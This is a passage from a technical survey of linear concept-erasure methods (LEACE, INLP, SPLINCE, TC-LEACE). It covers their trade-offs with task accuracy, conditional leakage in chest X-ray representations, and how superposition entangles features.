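When we restore the hospital's correlation, 70% of patients with tubes have a collapsed lung, compared with 30% of the others. The average of y is now 0.4 with a tube and −0.4 without, so the group means move to (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8). LEACE becomes r(x) = (x₁ − 1.25x₂, 0).

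| Lung and tube | Original | LEACE, independent | LEACE, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed, tube | (1.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| Collapsed, no tube | (0.4, −0.8) | (1, 0) | (1.4, 0) |
| Healthy, tube | (−0.4, 0.8) | (−1, 0) | (−1.4, 0) |
| Healthy, no tube | (−1.6, −0.8) | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0) |

In the correlated case, the first number is y − 0.4z. LEACE has subtracted the concept direction plus 0.4 of the task direction, because patients with tubes are more likely to have a collapsed lung. A least-squares predictor can now explain 84% of the variance in the diagnosis, down from 100%. This matches the limit of 1 − r² for r = 0.4, so LEACE does no more damage than necessary here by that measure.

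The last column also shows how little linear guardedness guarantees. Each kind of patient has a different value, so anyone with the table can look up who has a tube. Even guessing "tube" whenever the value is positive is right 70% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about convex losses such as squared error, not accuracy. Least squares and logistic regression would each give every patient the same prediction. Independence would force a 20% error rate in diagnosis, but LEACE doesn't achieve independence, and the sign of the value still gives every diagnosis correctly.

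### Scrubbing parts of speech from language models

*LEACE* also tested erasing a concept from every layer of a language model, which it calls *concept scrubbing*. The experiments targeted part-of-speech information in seven LLaMA and Pythia models, with between 160 million and 30 billion parameters. Because editing one layer changes what later layers receive, the researchers fitted the erasers in order. They fitted an eraser to the first layer, applied it, passed the edited activations to the next layer, and repeated the process through the last layer.

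They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them on about 4.2 million more. A separate program, spaCy, labelled the parts of speech. As a control, they erased as many random directions as LEACE removes. They also tested SAL, an earlier method that removes the same directions as LEACE but by orthogonal projection, without whitening.

The table shows the loss in bits per byte of text for five of the models, where lower is better. The last row gives the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is, without context.

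| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequency only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions did almost no harm, so the number of dimensions erased can't explain the damage. The control is imperfect, though, because directions that distinguish nouns from verbs probably carry more of the activations' variance than random ones do, which would make erasing them a larger edit.

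The researchers take the results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. Some loss was surely unavoidable, since knowing that a noun is likely to come next helps to predict the next word. But after LEACE, all three Pythia models in the table did worse than the predictor that ignores context. Missing information can't explain scores that bad, because that predictor uses even less information. The models' weights stayed fixed, so their layers were probably processing inputs incorrectly because they were unlike any received in training.

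SAL's extra damage comes from the method, because LEACE removes the same linear information from the same models with less damage. A researcher who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech.

Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can lengthen a vector. At certain layers of some models, it made the activations grow until the computation failed. The researchers fixed this by blending LEACE with SAL just enough to keep the total variance from rising.

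### When the probe learns the task

INLP depends on its probe finding the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can pick up the task instead, even under ideal conditions. In the paper's setting, some coordinates of the representation contain only the concept and the others contain only the task. The concept coordinates are enough to predict the concept perfectly, so a probe doesn't need the task coordinates.

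Their proof concerns max-margin training, which chooses the boundary with the greatest distance to the nearest training examples. A clean probe uses only the concept coordinates. If it is turned slightly towards the task coordinates, with the length of its weight vector unchanged, it can keep 99% of its weight on the concept coordinates and put about 14% on the task coordinates, since 0.99² + 0.14² ≈ 1. The nearest examples then lose only 1% of their distance from the boundary and gain 14% of whatever the task coordinates contribute. If the task coordinates of those few examples also separate the concept's two values, which is likely when the concept and task are correlated, a small enough turn increases the margin, because examples further away still won't be the nearest. Training therefore selects a tilted probe, although the tilt doesn't make any more of its predictions correct.

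INLP then projects along this tilted direction, which mixes the two kinds of coordinates. A coordinate that used to encode only the task now also depends on the concept, and later rounds can't undo the mixing because each projection discards a dimension. With enough rounds, the whole representation can shrink to zero.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers only on examples with the same concept value, so that the classifiers wouldn't use the concept. Removing the concept should leave such a classifier unchanged. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Two others classified tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. The fourth detected number words in artificial sentences, with sentence length as the concept. The researchers varied how often the concept and task labels agreed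 in the data for INLP, from 50% (no correlation) upwards.

On the artificial sentences, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance at every level of correlation, and did so faster when the correlation was stronger. On the contradiction task, accuracy also fell to chance at every level except 50%. On the two tweet tasks, it fell below 60% whenever there was a correlation. These classifiers stayed fixed during erasure, so refitting them might have recovered some accuracy in the earlier rounds.

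Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy falls doesn't solve the problem. In the artificial data with 80% agreement, changing the sentence length at that point moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before the erasure.

These results also undermine *amnesic probing*, which infers that a model relied on a concept if the model's performance drops after INLP removes the concept. Here, performance dropped for classifiers that had never used the concept. Adversarial training, which trains the representation to defeat a probe, only partly reduced the contradiction classifier's reliance on negation words and brought no significant reduction on the other three tasks. It could also make a classifier start using a concept it had not used before.

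Kumar and colleagues suspect that any method based on probes will fail in similar ways. LEACE doesn't train a probe, and it projects only once, so it can't destroy a representation through repeated projections. But it can still make a classifier depend on the concept when it didn't before. Suppose the hospital's representation were (y, z), with no overlap between the directions, and a classifier used only the first number. With the 70/30 correlation, LEACE would turn that number into y − 0.4z, which depends on the tube. This would happen even with perfect estimates, because y is higher on average for patients with tubes. Linear guardedness requires equal averages, so LEACE has to offset the difference.

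### Keeping the covariance with the task

LEACE makes the smallest edit, but it never sees the task label, and a small edit may still remove what the task needs. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proposed a variant called SPLINCE that takes the task label into account. If P is the eraser's matrix, SPLINCE makes the smallest edit that satisfies two conditions:

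P·Cov(X, Z) = 0 and P·Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y).

The first condition is linear guardedness for the concept Z. The second is that the representation's covariance with the task Y stays unchanged. Both can be met unless meeting the first removes a direction that covaries with the task.

On the correlated hospital data, all three one-step erasers turn an X-ray into y − 0.4z times a fixed vector, and only the vector differs. The third column gives the squared length of the covariance with the diagnosis after erasure, as a share of its original value.

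| Eraser | Fixed vector | Task covariance kept | Mean squared edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | (0.39, −0.49) | 17% | 2.15 |
| LEACE | (1, 0) | 43% | 1.64 |
| SPLINCE | (1.48, 0.38) | 100% | 1.95 |

SPLINCE restores the covariance by amplifying what is left, and doesn't recover anything the other two methods have lost. The same happened when Holsteg and colleagues erased smiling from photographs while preserving glasses, in data where smiling and glasses usually occurred together. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without.

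Amplification can help when the part of the model that uses the representation stays fixed. Holsteg and colleagues edited the last layer of three Llama language models to stop a job's stereotype from influencing the choice between "he" and "she", while trying to preserve the influence of factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". They measured each influence as the factor by which a one-point rise in a job's score multiplied the odds of "he", so a factor of 1 means no influence.

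| Model and influence | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B, factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B, stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B, factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

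All three methods nearly eliminated the influence of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept the most influence from factual gender. But on both Llama 2 models, SPLINCE raised that influence well above its original level, so preserving the covariance didn't preserve the model's behaviour. When the researchers edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factor for factual gender rose to 78.17.

SPLINCE also improved two of the three models on a test of identifying which of two people a pronoun refers to. Llama 2 7B, however, did worse on the test as Holsteg and colleagues edited more layers. They acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance is the right goal.

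### Why refitting cancels the difference

Holsteg and colleagues also proved that SPLINCE has no advantage over LEACE if someone refits a linear model with no regularisation (a penalty on large weights) after the erasure. For any two projections that remove the same directions, the refitted models make identical predictions for every input, provided that the training loss has a single best solution.

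In the hospital example, every eraser in the comparison keeps y − 0.4z but stores it along a different vector. A classifier fitted to one eraser's output can make the same predictions from another's if we adjust its weights. In general, when two projections remove the same directions, an invertible linear map relates their outputs. We can therefore convert any weights for one output into weights for the other that give the same predictions and the same loss, and converting the best weights for one gives the best weights for the other.

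A penalty on large weights breaks this equivalence, because a classifier needs larger weights to use a weak signal than a strong one. Holsteg and colleagues found that SPLINCE's advantage in a biography experiment disappeared as they reduced the penalty. On the full biography collection, with 28 professions, a fixed classifier's accuracy was 78.4% after SAL and 81.1% after either LEACE or SPLINCE. When the classifier was refitted with a penalty, its accuracy was between 81.5% and 81.6% after all three methods, and 81.6% on unedited representations.

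The choice among these projections therefore can't cause any loss for a refitted, unpenalised linear model. The loss depends on which directions the eraser removes, and linear guardedness requires every affine eraser to remove the differences between the group means. Suppose we make tubes and diagnoses independent again and add random noise with variance 1 to both numbers in the hospital's representation. A linear model could explain 45% of the variance in the diagnosis before erasure, but only 39% after it, whichever of the three erasers we used. Since tubes and diagnoses are uncorrelated here, the loss arises because the representation encodes them in overlapping directions.

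If the representation is the problem, changing it before erasure might help. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) tests this on four datasets. It measures worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's accuracy on the combination of task and concept labels it handles worst. LEACE and SPLINCE scored the same on three datasets and within half a point of each other on the fourth, roughly as the theorem predicts.

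One of the datasets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of land and water birds against land or water backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy on it was 56.5% before erasure and 13.7% after either LEACE or SPLINCE. It was 74.5% when Pont and Garth trained a transformation to separate the task from the concept before applying LEACE. That is higher than the accuracy before erasure, so the transformation must have done more than prevent damage, and we can't use the gain to measure how much of LEACE's loss was avoidable.

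## Can the loss be split into a necessary and an avoidable part?

We can estimate how much of LEACE's damage comes from its goal by keeping the representation fixed and giving the eraser a different goal. He et al. did this with hospital X-rays. They compared LEACE, which hides chest tubes across all patients, with a new eraser that aims for separation, hiding them only among patients with the same diagnosis. Any accuracy that LEACE loses and the new eraser keeps is therefore roughly the loss caused by hiding the correlation between chest tubes and diagnosis.

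An earlier paper, *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024), divided the loss differently. It estimated one limit on accuracy for an ideal predictor that already knows the labels, and another for the best predictor that has to learn from the data. No predictor can exceed the first limit, and only one with extra data can exceed the second. When the paper required separation, the first limit stayed at almost 100% on celebrity photographs and census records, while the second was roughly 20 to 40 points lower. Correlation between the labels therefore explained hardly any of that shortfall. But these limits describe the best possible predictor, so they can't show why a particular eraser did damage.

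### What the diagnosis gives away

He and colleagues use AUROC to measure the permitted inference, which here is predicting from the diagnosis alone whether a patient has a tube. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with a tube scores higher than a random patient without one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose the score is just the diagnosis, and let p and q again be the shares of patients with a collapsed lung among those with and without tubes. The patient with the tube ranks higher with probability p(1 − q), lower with probability (1 − p)q, and equal otherwise. So

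AUROC = ½ + ½[p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q] = ½ + ½(p − q).

The *ceiling* on permitted inference is one half plus half the base-rate gap. In our imaginary hospital, where the gap is 0.4, the ceiling is 0.7. If anyone can use a representation to exceed this ceiling, the representation has conditional leakage.

The idea comes from privacy research. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tried to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records, with and without access to a model trained on such records. When they had 5,000 other records to learn from, 62% of their 100 most confident picks were correct without the model and 60% when they could query it. When they had only 50, 24% were correct without the model and 50% when they could inspect its internals. So permitted inference can still harm someone, because an outsider may learn the correlations it relies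 on from a released model.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) proved that if every input leaves some doubt about its task label, a useful representation must reveal more about at least one attribute than the label does. The goal of He and colleagues is easier because they protect only one attribute.

### Splitting the covariance

LEACE removes all covariance between the representation X and the concept A, which is 1 for a patient with a tube and 0 for one without. That covariance has two parts. Let s be the share of patients with a collapsed lung, and use the subscripts 1 and 0 for patients with and without one. For each diagnosis, c is the covariance of X with A among those patients, m is their mean representation, and r is the share of them with tubes. Then

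Cov(X, A) = [(1 − s)c₀ + s·c₁] + s(1 − s)(r₁ − r₀)(m₁ − m₀).

The bracket contains the information X gives about tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The last term arises from the diagnosis, because patients with collapsed lungs have different X-rays and also have tubes more often.

In the two-number example from the last section, with the 70/30 correlation, the part within diagnoses is about (0.25, 0.34) and the part through the diagnosis is about (0.25, 0.06). LEACE has to make their sum zero, which doesn't require removing both. It turned each X-ray into y − 0.4z, where y is the diagnosis and z is the tube. For this new number, the part within diagnoses is −0.168 and the part through the diagnosis is +0.168, so they cancel.

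They have to cancel like this whenever the task and the concept are correlated and the task signal survives. If the average representation still differs between diagnoses, the last term isn't zero, so the bracket can't be zero either, and a linear predictor can detect tubes within at least one diagnosis. Removing that leakage makes the bracket zero, so the last term must also be zero, which means the diagnoses have the same average representation. LEACE must therefore either destroy the linear task signal or leave linear leakage within diagnoses. This is the linear version of the conflict between independence and separation.

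The cancellation also makes some patients harder to classify than others. Suppose a linear task score separates collapsed from healthy lungs by a distance d, whether or not there is a tube. LEACE then lowers the scores of patients with tubes by (p − q)d relative to patients with the same diagnosis but no tube. In the example, a collapsed lung with a tube scores 0.6 and a healthy lung without one scores −0.6, a difference of only 1.2. The difference between a collapsed lung without a tube and a healthy lung with one is 2.8. It would therefore take much less noise for a classifier to confuse the first pair, and the correlation also makes such pairs more common.

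### How a leak can pass an audit

A common check compares how accurately an attacker can guess the erased concept with how accurately it can be guessed from the task label alone. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) erased gender from representations meant for recognising smiles. A neural network could then guess gender with 54.8% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for the best guess from the smile label. They concluded that the representation revealed no more about gender than the predicted smile did.

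Our example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. After LEACE, we can flip the sign of the remaining number and use it as a score for tubes. Among all patients, this score ranks someone with a tube above someone without one only 51% of the time, far below the 70% that the diagnosis allows. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it ranks the one with a tube higher every time. The 51% figure hides this leak because it also includes comparisons between patients with different diagnoses.

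He and colleagues therefore give the attacker the true diagnosis, measure its AUROC within each diagnosis, and average the results. If this conditional AUROC exceeds 0.5 by more than noise, there is conditional leakage.

Even if two concepts are fully independent, the erased one may still be recoverable. Suppose tubes and collapsed lungs are unrelated, each occurring in half of all patients, and an eraser outputs 1 for patients who have exactly one of the two and 0 for everyone else. The output alone gives no information about who has a tube, but a doctor who also knows whether a patient has a collapsed lung can work out whether that patient has a tube.

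### An eraser that keeps the permitted inference

*Task-conditional LEACE*, or TC-LEACE, removes c₀ and c₁ and leaves the term that runs through the diagnosis. It uses LEACE's formula, but the projection covers the two within-diagnosis directions instead of the single overall one, so it may remove two dimensions where LEACE removes one. Among affine erasers that remove both c₀ and c₁, it changes the representations least.

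In our example, it turns every X-ray into y·(1.24, 0.32), which contains only the diagnosis. A linear predictor can then explain all the variance in the diagnosis, up from 84% after LEACE, and the tube is detectable only through its correlation with the diagnosis.

In general, TC-LEACE leaves

Cov(X′, A) = (r₁ − r₀)·Cov(X′, W),

where X′ is the erased representation and W is the diagnosis. This is the covariance that the permitted inference would produce by itself. TC-LEACE can still damage the task if the directions that distinguish diagnoses overlap with those that reveal tubes within a diagnosis, and it guarantees nothing against nonlinear predictors.

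Fitting the map requires X-rays labelled with both the tube and the diagnosis, but the hospital can then apply the same map to every new X-ray without knowing either. Eid and colleagues instead fit a separate LEACE projection for each task label, so they have to predict the label before choosing a projection. Zhao and colleagues, in their work on conditional learning, also aimed to hide a concept among examples with the same task label, but they did this while training the network, using one adversary per label.

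### The chest X-ray experiment

CANDID-PTX is a collection of 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, on which experts outlined collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and chest tubes. Pneumothorax appears in 3,196 images, a tube appears in 1,423, and 1,253 images show both. Pneumothorax is therefore present in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without, a base-rate gap of about 0.77. The ceiling on permitted inference is 0.886.

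He and colleagues turned each image into 768 numbers with RAD-DINO, a model that its developers had trained on other chest X-rays. They fitted the erasers on some patients and tested them on others. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on the erased representations to diagnose pneumothorax. They also trained both kinds of classifier to detect tubes. All results in the table are AUROCs.

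| Measurement | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, all patients, best attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

The linear classifier lost 0.176 under LEACE but only 0.042 under TC-LEACE. The difference of 0.134, about three quarters of the loss, came from hiding the permitted inference from linear models. Holstege and colleagues proved that erasers removing the same directions are equivalent for a refitted linear model, so a better linear eraser with LEACE's goal couldn't have prevented this loss. He and colleagues confirmed this with SPLINCE, whose results for refitted linear models differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009. This part of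 the loss is therefore necessary if the hospital insists on hiding tubes across the whole population, but avoidable if it accepts that a diagnosis gives some information about treatment.

The distribution of the loss across comparisons supports this explanation. Comparisons between a patient with a tube and one without account for 73% of LEACE's loss. Nearly all of these pair an X-ray of a treated pneumothorax with one showing neither a pneumothorax nor a tube. The linear classifier ranked the treated pneumothorax higher in about 95% of such pairs before erasure, 61% after LEACE and 89% after TC-LEACE.

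Some of the remaining 0.042 is probably lost evidence, since a visible tube helps identify a pneumothorax that is otherwise hard to see. But AUROC also fell from 0.886 to 0.854 among patients without tubes, where a tube can't serve as evidence. Either RAD-DINO stores the two findings in overlapping directions, or TC-LEACE estimated the directions badly, or both. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, so we can't treat the 0.042 as a measure of model entanglement.

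The neural network lost only 0.021 under LEACE. Most of what the linear classifier had lost was still in the representation, in a form that a network could use. But the network could still diagnose well partly because LEACE hadn't hidden the tubes from networks either, as the attacker's 0.804 shows, so the small loss doesn't mean that tubes can be hidden with little damage to diagnosis. If the representation had been independent of the tube, the error rates for patients with and without tubes would have added up to at least 0.77, by Zhao and Gordon's bound.

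### What the lost accuracy bought

LEACE did more damage than TC-LEACE but gave almost no extra protection among patients with the same diagnosis. The best attacker reached 0.771 after LEACE and 0.767 after TC-LEACE, a difference well within the margin of 0.0785 that He and colleagues set by repeating the attack with shuffled tube labels. Both figures are far above 0.5, so neither eraser would stop a determined recipient from learning about a patient's treatment.

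Without the diagnosis, the best attacker scored 0.804 after LEACE and 0.857 after TC-LEACE. Both scores are below the ceiling of 0.886, so an auditor running an ordinary audit would have approved both releases. The auditor would also have wrongly preferred LEACE, because TC-LEACE is designed to keep the permitted inference and therefore looks leakier.

The linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE, although TC-LEACE is supposed to block linear attackers within each diagnosis. That guarantee covers only the data used for fitting. Only 170 images show a tube without pneumothorax, and about 100 of them were available to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same representations that they released, the linear attacker's AUROC in the two diagnoses was 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE, about chance, but still 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE.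 So TC-LEACE's linear leakage came from estimation error, while the covariance formula requires part of LEACE's.

Another method made the leak worse. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, predict each representation from attributes such as age, sex and race, and subtract the prediction. In their test, the AUROC for detecting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. But when He and colleagues applied the method to tubes, the AUROC for detecting them with a neural network given the diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944. The method subtracts the same vector from every patient with a tube, and part of that vector represents pneumothorax itself. Treated patients therefore look less ill than untreated patients with the same diagnosis, and the network can use this new difference to detect tubes.

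### How much of the original accuracy was worth keeping?

A chest tube, or drain, shows that a doctor has already found and treated the pneumothorax, so a classifier that relies on drains is least useful for the patients who most need a diagnosis. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a well-known classifier whose AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports a similar problem in a newer model, MedCLIP. In one collection of X-rays without pneumothorax, probes on the model were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present.

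Before erasure, RAD-DINO's linear classifier also did better on treated cases than on untreated ones. After LEACE it did much worse on treated cases than on untreated ones, and after TC-LEACE slightly better. A hospital that screens untreated patients would care more about comparisons in which nobody has a tube. LEACE lowered AUROC on those by 0.078 and TC-LEACE by 0.032. LEACE therefore removed more than a misleading shortcut. It also made the classifier worse on patients without a tube, because the direction it erased partly overlapped with the direction for the diagnosis.

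### Does the loss grow with the correlation?

One medical example has only one base-rate gap, so He and colleagues varied the gap using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They treated one labelled attribute as the task and another as the concept. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, and 85 had enough photographs of every combination. The gaps ranged from 0 to 0.684, and the largest was for smiling as the task and high cheekbones as the concept. They repeated the experiment with four general-purpose image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE.

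They also tested whether one can predict the loss before erasing anything. The prediction assumes that a classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width in every group, and that LEACE does nothing except shift the groups. Let g be the base-rate gap, here taken as positive, and let a be the classifier's AUROC among examples with the same concept value. For pairs that follow the correlation, such as a treated pneumothorax and a clear X-ray, the predicted AUROC is

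Φ[(1 − g)·Φ⁻¹(a)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the opposite pairs, 1 + g replaces 1 − g. If a is 0.9 and the gap is 0.4, the prediction is 0.78 for the first kind of pair and 0.96 for the second. The full calculation allows a to differ between the groups and weights each kind of pair by how common it is.

On CelebA, LEACE reduced the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.011 to 0.014 on average, depending on the encoder, counting only the loss from pairs with different concept values. For the third of the pairs with the largest gaps, this loss was 0.031 to 0.039. Neural networks lost at most 0.0031 even there. Predictions made from the unedited representations were off by about 0.003 on average and explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs. A regression on the gap alone explained only 41% to 53%, because the loss also depends on how well the classifier separates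 the task labels before erasure. For the chest X-rays, the same method predicted a loss of 0.146, but the measured loss was 0.128 because LEACE only partly equalised the group averages on new patients.

TC-LEACE reduced the loss mainly where theory predicts. In the third of pairs with the largest gaps, it removed about two thirds of the loss. It removed almost none in the middle third, and in the third with the smallest gaps it did slightly more damage than LEACE, by 0.0003 to 0.0009. When the task and concept are nearly unrelated, there is little permitted inference to preserve, and removing a second dimension does some damage of its own.

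He and colleagues had predicted that TC-LEACE would significantly reduce this loss across all 85 pairs, but the prediction failed. The p-values for the four encoders were between 0.014 and 0.039 before correction for twelve tests, and between 0.056 and 0.109 after it. On average, TC-LEACE still did better for every encoder. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, so the test included many cases where the theory predicts little or no benefit. The result for strongly correlated pairs looks convincing, but it is descriptive and does not come from a planned test.

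On CelebA, the conditional AUROC after LEACE averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, and more than 91% of the original conditional leakage remained for every encoder. TC-LEACE lowered the AUROC by less than 0.01. The CelebA attributes show how the loss varies with correlation, but they aren't information that anyone needs to keep secret.

The evidence from a realistic release therefore rests on one task and one concept at one hospital. DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP gave similar results, with TC-LEACE recovering about three quarters of the linear loss, but both were tested on X-rays from the same patients, with the same rare group. He and colleagues had also explored these X-rays before fixing their hypotheses, whereas they kept the main CelebA data sealed. The correlation may also differ elsewhere. A tube is visible in 39% of the pneumothorax images in CANDID-PTX, compared with 80% in the test set that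 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined. Because both erasers are linear, the experiment measures only the accuracy lost to linear protection. It does not measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose by hiding tubes from neural networks, either within each diagnosis or across all patients.

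## How can a model tie together concepts that are independent?

Overlapping directions in RAD-DINO may explain part of the diagnostic loss that remained after TC-LEACE. Some overlap wouldn't be surprising, since chest tubes and collapsed lungs often occur together. But superposition can also make unrelated concepts overlap when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

Large models can hardly avoid superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a vector of 4,096 numbers. A 4,096-dimensional space can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so the tokens cannot each have a direction perpendicular to all the others.

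They describe the cost of sharing with a short formula. Suppose a representation h is a sum of features, where each feature i has a strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1. If we read feature j by projecting h onto its direction, we get

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is the strength we wanted. The rest is *interference*, which is zero only if all other active features are perpendicular to this one or their contributions cancel.

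### What erasure costs when dimensions are scarce

A model can store three independent features, f₁, f₂ and f₃, each with variance 1, in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. Any two directions have an overlap of −½, so projecting onto the first one gives f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃. The interference from f₂ and f₃ has variance ¼ + ¼ = ½, compared with 1 for the signal. A linear predictor can therefore explain 1/(1 + ½), or 2/3, of the variance of f₁.

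Erasing f₂ to achieve linear guardedness requires removing its whole direction, which leaves a single number proportional to f₁ − f₃. This removes the interference from f₂, but f₃ now has as much weight as f₁, so a linear predictor can explain only 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2, of the variance of f₁. Erasing f₂ has therefore made f₁ harder to predict linearly, although the two are independent.

If the features are Gaussian, no other eraser, even a nonlinear one, can do better with this representation. But a model with a third dimension could store all three features separately, so that one could be erased without damaging the others. The loss therefore comes entirely from how the model stores the features, not from correlation or the choice of eraser.

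The three directions wouldn't have to be perpendicular. In the hospital example with independent tubes and diagnoses, the two directions overlapped by 0.6, but LEACE left the diagnosis intact because there were as many dimensions as features and no noise.

We can also calculate how much damage superposition does in total. For uncorrelated features stored in m dimensions, the shares of variance that linear predictors can explain always add up to m. (In the plane, three shares of 2/3 make 2.) Erasing one feature removes one dimension, so the total falls by 1. If R² is the share that was explained for the erased feature, its own disappearance accounts for R² of the fall, and the other features together lose

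1 − R².

In the example this is 1/3, or 1/6 for each remaining feature. However many features share the space, erasing one makes the others lose less than one whole feature in total. A few close neighbours may be badly damaged, but superposition of this kind can't explain why a one-dimensional edit would noticeably harm hundreds of unrelated abilities. When that happens, we should suspect correlations, or later layers that can't handle the edited activations, as in the experiments on scrubbing parts of speech.

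Most features of real text are also absent most of the time, which reduces the damage further. Suppose our three features are never negative and each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others. The number left after erasure, f₁ − f₃, is positive when only f₁ is present and negative when only f₃ is present. A nonlinear predictor can therefore recover both features exactly, except in the 0.25% of inputs that contain both.

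### How correlated data create overlap

Elhage and colleagues popularised the idea of superposition with toy models published in 2022. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, that work mostly considered sparse, uncorrelated features. The small networks arranged these features in regular shapes that kept overlaps small, and removed much of the remaining interference with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In this account, interference is noise that a network learns to minimise.

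Later work found that interference can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each input listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. Under strong compression, words that often occur together received overlapping directions. For example, the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, which makes the list easier to reconstruct when a passage contains both words.

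The word "Beatles" is an extreme example. The autoencoder explained more than half the variance in whether a passage contained the word, but it reconstructed almost nothing when "Beatles" was the only word in the input. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that mentioned the band. "Beatles" barely has a direction of its own, so removing the words around it would remove most of "Beatles" too.

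Training often favours this kind of sharing because it commonly includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. Giving each of 10,000 words its own direction of length 1 makes the squared weights add up to about 10,000, whereas projecting all the words onto 1,000 shared dimensions reduces the total to about 1,000. In the experiment, the clusters of related words weakened as the autoencoder grew from 200 dimensions to 800, but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. In a smaller test with 12 correlated features, the overlap disappeared once the network had 12 dimensions.

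The directions stay fixed after training, even if the model later processes texts in which the words are unrelated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* notes that interference then no longer aligns well with the signal. For instance, a passage about President Harrison would still provide some evidence for "Beatles". The ReLU would usually suppress this false evidence, but an eraser that removed "Harrison" would still remove part of "Beatles". A correlation in the training data can thus create entanglement in the model that persists when the correlation is gone.

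Correlation doesn't always make directions overlap. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to decide which of seven classes had the most evidence, using only two dimensions. When they made the evidence for two classes appear together, the networks placed those classes at right angles. Mixing them would have caused errors, because the networks had to tell which one was stronger. In the word experiment, mixing helped because one word was evidence for the other. So to predict an overlap, we need to know both what was correlated and what the model was trained to do.

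Stevinson and colleagues also compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. With uncorrelated inputs, the arrangement of the classes varied widely between networks. When the activity of all the classes followed a common cycle, the arrangements were nearly identical. This suggests comparing training runs on the same data. If two concepts overlap in one run but not in another, the data can't have required the overlap. Consistent overlap is harder to interpret, because a shared architecture or training method could also produce it.

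Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and varied the size of the layer before the output. The average overlap between class directions, ignoring sign, was 0.61 when that layer had two dimensions and 0.12 when it had ten. The pattern of overlaps was similar across training runs, with correlations of 0.80 or more and with cats near dogs. So even with very few dimensions, visual similarity largely determined which classes shared directions.

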